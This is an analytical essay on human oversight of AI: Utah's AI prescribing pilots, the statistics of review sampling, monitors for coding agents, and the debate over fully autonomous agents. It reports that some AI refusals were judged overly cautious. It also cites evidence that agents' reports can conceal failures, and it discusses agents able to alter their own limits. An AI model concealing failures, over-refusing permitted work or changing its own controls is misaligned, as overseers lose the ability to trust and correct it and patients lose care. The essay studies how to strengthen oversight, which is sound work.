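ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician checks 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events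 and written approval from the state.

Accounts of the pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one approving physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. The sampling frequency matters because a fault can go undetected about four times as long with monthly checks as with weekly ones.

The pilot plan specifies the evidence and the approver in advance, which many organisations fail to do. The number of prescriptions limits what the evidence can show. If a share p of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that n prescriptions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. An error rate as high as roughly 3/n would still produce no errors in n prescriptions at least 5% of the time.

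| Prescriptions reviewed, with no errors | Where that number might come from | Highest error rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The first stage | 3% |
| 500 | The first two stages together, if the second ends at the 500th patient | 0.6% |
| 50 | One later sample | 5.8% |
| 30,000 | More than 11 years of weekly samples of 50 | 0.01% |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 65%, like the hypothetical team tested with planted errors, finding no errors in 500 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 0.9%. Combining the two stages also assumes that the company does not change the system between them.

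The pilot can pass even if physicians disagree with some prescriptions. If they agree with 95 of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 2% to 11%. A disagreement may only reflect a preference for one cream over another, so the state should ask what each disagreement was about. It should also ask who judged it, since Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot.

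Suppose that in the third stage the true error rate rises to 2%, perhaps because a new phone camera changes how skin looks in the photographs. A sample of 50 prescriptions would have only about a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Reaching a 95% chance would take three samples, which means three weeks if sampling is weekly and three months if it is monthly. If the service issues 500 prescriptions a month, about 30 patients would get a wrong prescription in those three months.

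A single error is also weak evidence that the error rate has changed. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.6%, a sample of 50 would contain an error about 26% of the time, so a rule of halting the service after any error would often halt it needlessly. A better response to one error is to review all the other prescriptions from the same period, which takes a few days of a physician's time and can distinguish bad luck from a real change.

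Detecting rare, severe harms requires another method. If one patient in 10,000 suffers a serious harm, a group of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including such a case. The company requires a physician to review every reported side effect, which helps by focusing attention on cases where harm is already apparent. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients also have weekly check-ins. Neither measure would find a skin cancer that the system had mistaken for acne if the patient noticed nothing wrong. To check for this error, physicians could examine a small group of patients in person, or the state could test the system on photographs of skin cancers and count how many it refers to a doctor.

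### What Utah's earlier pilot adds

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. In January the company said its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of live use, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, or 97% after a second physician reviewed the disputed ones. The figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is a good argument for starting with full review, even when earlier test results are impressive.

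Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's refusals to be overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. Approving more may well be right for patients, but the physicians have not assessed the tuned system. The count of reviewed cases should therefore restart for any kind of request the change affects.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays later data covering 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals were the completed ones, such disagreements occurred in more than 2% of them. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 50 would include no such disagreement more than a third of the time.

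The original plan, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was to review renewals for the first 250 patients before issue and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% each month. The first 250 patients average little more than one for each of the 190 medicines. Nonalgorithmic describes the quota as 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would be much better evidence, since a good record with blood pressure tablets reveals little about antidepressants. The plan also lists measures such as physicians' agreement with the AI, but its review process sets no passing score. The acne pilot's passing score of 95% is a modest improvement.

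Reviewing more cases would not expose mistakes that the AI and the reviewers share. Nonalgorithmic cites an article by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no evidence in the public documents that the system can access laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list are safe only with regular blood tests. The reviewing physicians judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so if that information omits a worrying test result, the AI and the reviewer could make the same mistake in 1,000 cases and agree on every one.

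Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter objecting to it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and the board asked for an immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot running but set up a joint working group, and board members helped design the acne pilot. Involving them earlier was sensible because objectors can still change the stages before a launch instead of only being able to ask for a halt afterwards. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected to the stages, warning that human review "becomes episodic rather than continuous". This happens in every staged plan that succeeds, so the objection is strongest where the later samples are too small to detect a decline.

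Either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the patients would then need a doctor, and the company's own proposal reports a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of all but five Utah counties. The proposal does preserve some contact with clinicians by limiting how many renewals a patient can have without seeing one. But Nonalgorithmic reports that the agreement releases the company from the usual duty to keep and provide each patient's medical record. A doctor who took over these patients would need those records, so the state should restore that duty before it allows the service to grow.

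### From approving actions to writing instructions

Whoever drew up Nolla's list of permitted treatments influences every prescription, and so affects more patients than a physician who reviews a single prescription. As automation increases, people exercise more of their control through such lists and instructions.

AI laboratories have gone further in this direction. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they reported using its model Claude in about 60% of their work, though more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of it. One engineer estimated that at least 70% of the job had become reviewing and revising code instead of writing it. By 2026, laboratories were using models on too large a scale for people to review each result. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. In Anthropic's search for past break-ins,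 Claude reviewed 9.2 million records. A person reviewing one record a minute, six hours a day and 220 days a year, would have needed about 116 years. Staff on such a project have to decide what the model should look for, which cases it should pass on to them and how they will know if it has missed any.

A mistaken approval usually affects one case, but a mistaken instruction affects every case until somebody notices. For example, a manager might tell a coding agent to delete test data more than 30 days old, without knowing that one team keeps its only copy of a customer's archive in the test area. A developer who approved deletions one by one might have recognised the archive's name.

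Instructions therefore need testing before they take effect. The company could apply each new instruction to the past month's log of about 88,000 actions (4,000 per working day) and list those the agent would have handled differently. Someone should then read every irreversible action on the list and a sample of the others. Each instruction also needs an owner and an expiry date, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for agents.

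People who approved cases also learned things that nobody wrote down. A reviewer who rejected three similar requests in a week knew that something had changed, and the manager could see the rejections in the figures. When people stop approving cases, there is no longer an override rate, which is the easiest measure of how often the system is wrong. Regulators lose information in the same way. Doctronic must report each month how often physicians agreed with its AI. But once it reaches the third phase, physicians will routinely review only 5–10% of renewals, so the state would have the least evidence about the AI in the phase where it has the most freedom.

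The system's own account of its work often replaces this knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed the automatic tests. They also cite evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures. A manager who reads only summaries written by agents may know less about the work than the tired reviewers did.

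Organisations can recover some of the lost knowledge by setting aside a fixed share of cases in which a person does the whole task without seeing the machine's answer, and then comparing the two results. In the acne service, for instance, a physician might prescribe unaided for ten patients a week. The comparison would give the state an error rate that doesn't depend on the company's software, and the work would keep the physician in practice. This would cost more than checking finished prescriptions, so a regulator may have to require it.

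### When nobody can check the work in time

Suppose the company's coding agent grows from 4,000 actions a day to 40,000, and its monitor still flags 5% of them. The six reviewers, who had about ten minutes for each flagged action, now have about one, and hiring 50 more reviewers is unrealistic.

The company could slow the agent to about 4,300 actions a day, which would restore the ten minutes but give up nearly nine-tenths of the work. This suits a temporary backlog, or a period when the company is building better checks, but it is hard to sustain if competitors have no cap. Even so, Rosenbacke and colleagues are right that building systems faster than anyone can check them is a choice and not a limit of science.

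Narrowing the task often sacrifices less. If four-fifths of the flagged actions come from changes to payment code, returning that code to developers leaves 400 flagged actions a day and more than five minutes to review each. The agent can keep working at full speed on the rest. Nolla similarly narrowed its task by leaving out severe acne and oral drugs.

Other automated systems can check the work at any volume. Under Doctronic's plan, for example, a language model judges every patient interaction. But it is hard to know how good the checker is, especially if it tends to miss the same errors as the first system. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors and the checker catches 90. A person who reads 500 of the outputs it passed will find no errors about 60% of the time. If the checker had caught only 70, the person would still find none about 21% of the time. Finding no errors in such a sample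 is therefore poor evidence that the checker works well. Planting known errors and counting how many it catches is a much better test.

Automated checking is most trustworthy where it needs no judgement. A program can verify a mathematical proof line by line, or confirm that a day's payments match the accounts, as fast as another system does the work. People still have to make sure the program is checking the right thing, but they can do that once, without time pressure. Companies have good reason to give agents more freedom on such work first.

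The company should not deploy the system for a task if an error would become irreversible before anyone could act, no safe limit is available, and no automated check has been shown to work. It should state what would change this decision, such as a way to undo the agent's actions or a checker that has passed a demanding test, so that the team does not submit the same request again with nothing changed.

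### The dispute over full autonomy

Some researchers would rule out the last step. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three co-authors arrange AI systems on a scale. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code outside any limits people have set. Each step up gives the system more control and increases the harm a mistake can do. Mitchell and her co-authors found many foreseeable harms at the top and no clear benefit that a more limited system could not provide.

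In their most vivid example, from 1980, American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews went to their aircraft. People then checked other warning systems, which showed no missiles, and concluded that the alarm was false. A system with the authority to launch a response might have done so before anyone made that check.

The best objection to the argument is that it compares autonomous agents with an ideal overseer. The officers of 1980 had a second source of information and strong reasons to doubt the first, but a developer who has clicked "approve" 300 times in a day has neither, as Mitchell and colleagues' own 2026 work on worn-out overseers shows. Removing a reviewer who no longer catches anything does not make the system more dangerous. The top of the scale is also hard to define, because ordinary coding agents already write and run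 new code, usually inside a sandbox.

This reply is a sound objection to a rule that a person must approve every action, but it does not justify an agent that can change its own limits. When approvals stop working, the company can still rely on restricted permissions and a way to halt the agent without its cooperation. If the agent could rewrite either, the company would lose the controls that are supposed to replace the tired reviewer. A defensive system can respond within milliseconds under fixed limits, so it is hard to see why it would need to alter them, even against attackers who move at machine speed, as some people may argue.

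The case for removing people from the loop is strongest where automation is measurably safer. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, so if software crashes less often than human drivers, requiring a driver leads to avoidable deaths. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with insurance claims for human drivers. Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Even allowing for Waymo's part in the study, a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

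Critics can reply that such figures cover only the harms frequent enough to measure. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated, by the same reasoning as for the 100 acne patients, that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of American drivers. Software can also fail in every car at once, because all of them may receive the same faulty update, whereas human drivers do not all make the same mistake at the same time. A good average can hide a bad result in one setting, such as the construction zones that led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

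These objections justify measuring safety separately for each setting and releasing updates to a few cars first, but they are a poor reason to put a driver back in a car that has fewer injury crashes without one.

The two arguments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A robotaxi has no driver, but it cannot decide to serve another city or relax its own speed limit. The company and the regulator make those decisions, and they can count crashes and compare them with human drivers' record. For an agent that chooses its own tasks and methods, nobody has a comparable record, and it is often unclear what should count as a failure. Utah may one day have good reason to let software prescribe acne cream without a physician's approval, but that would not be a reason to let the software expand the list of drugs it may prescribe.
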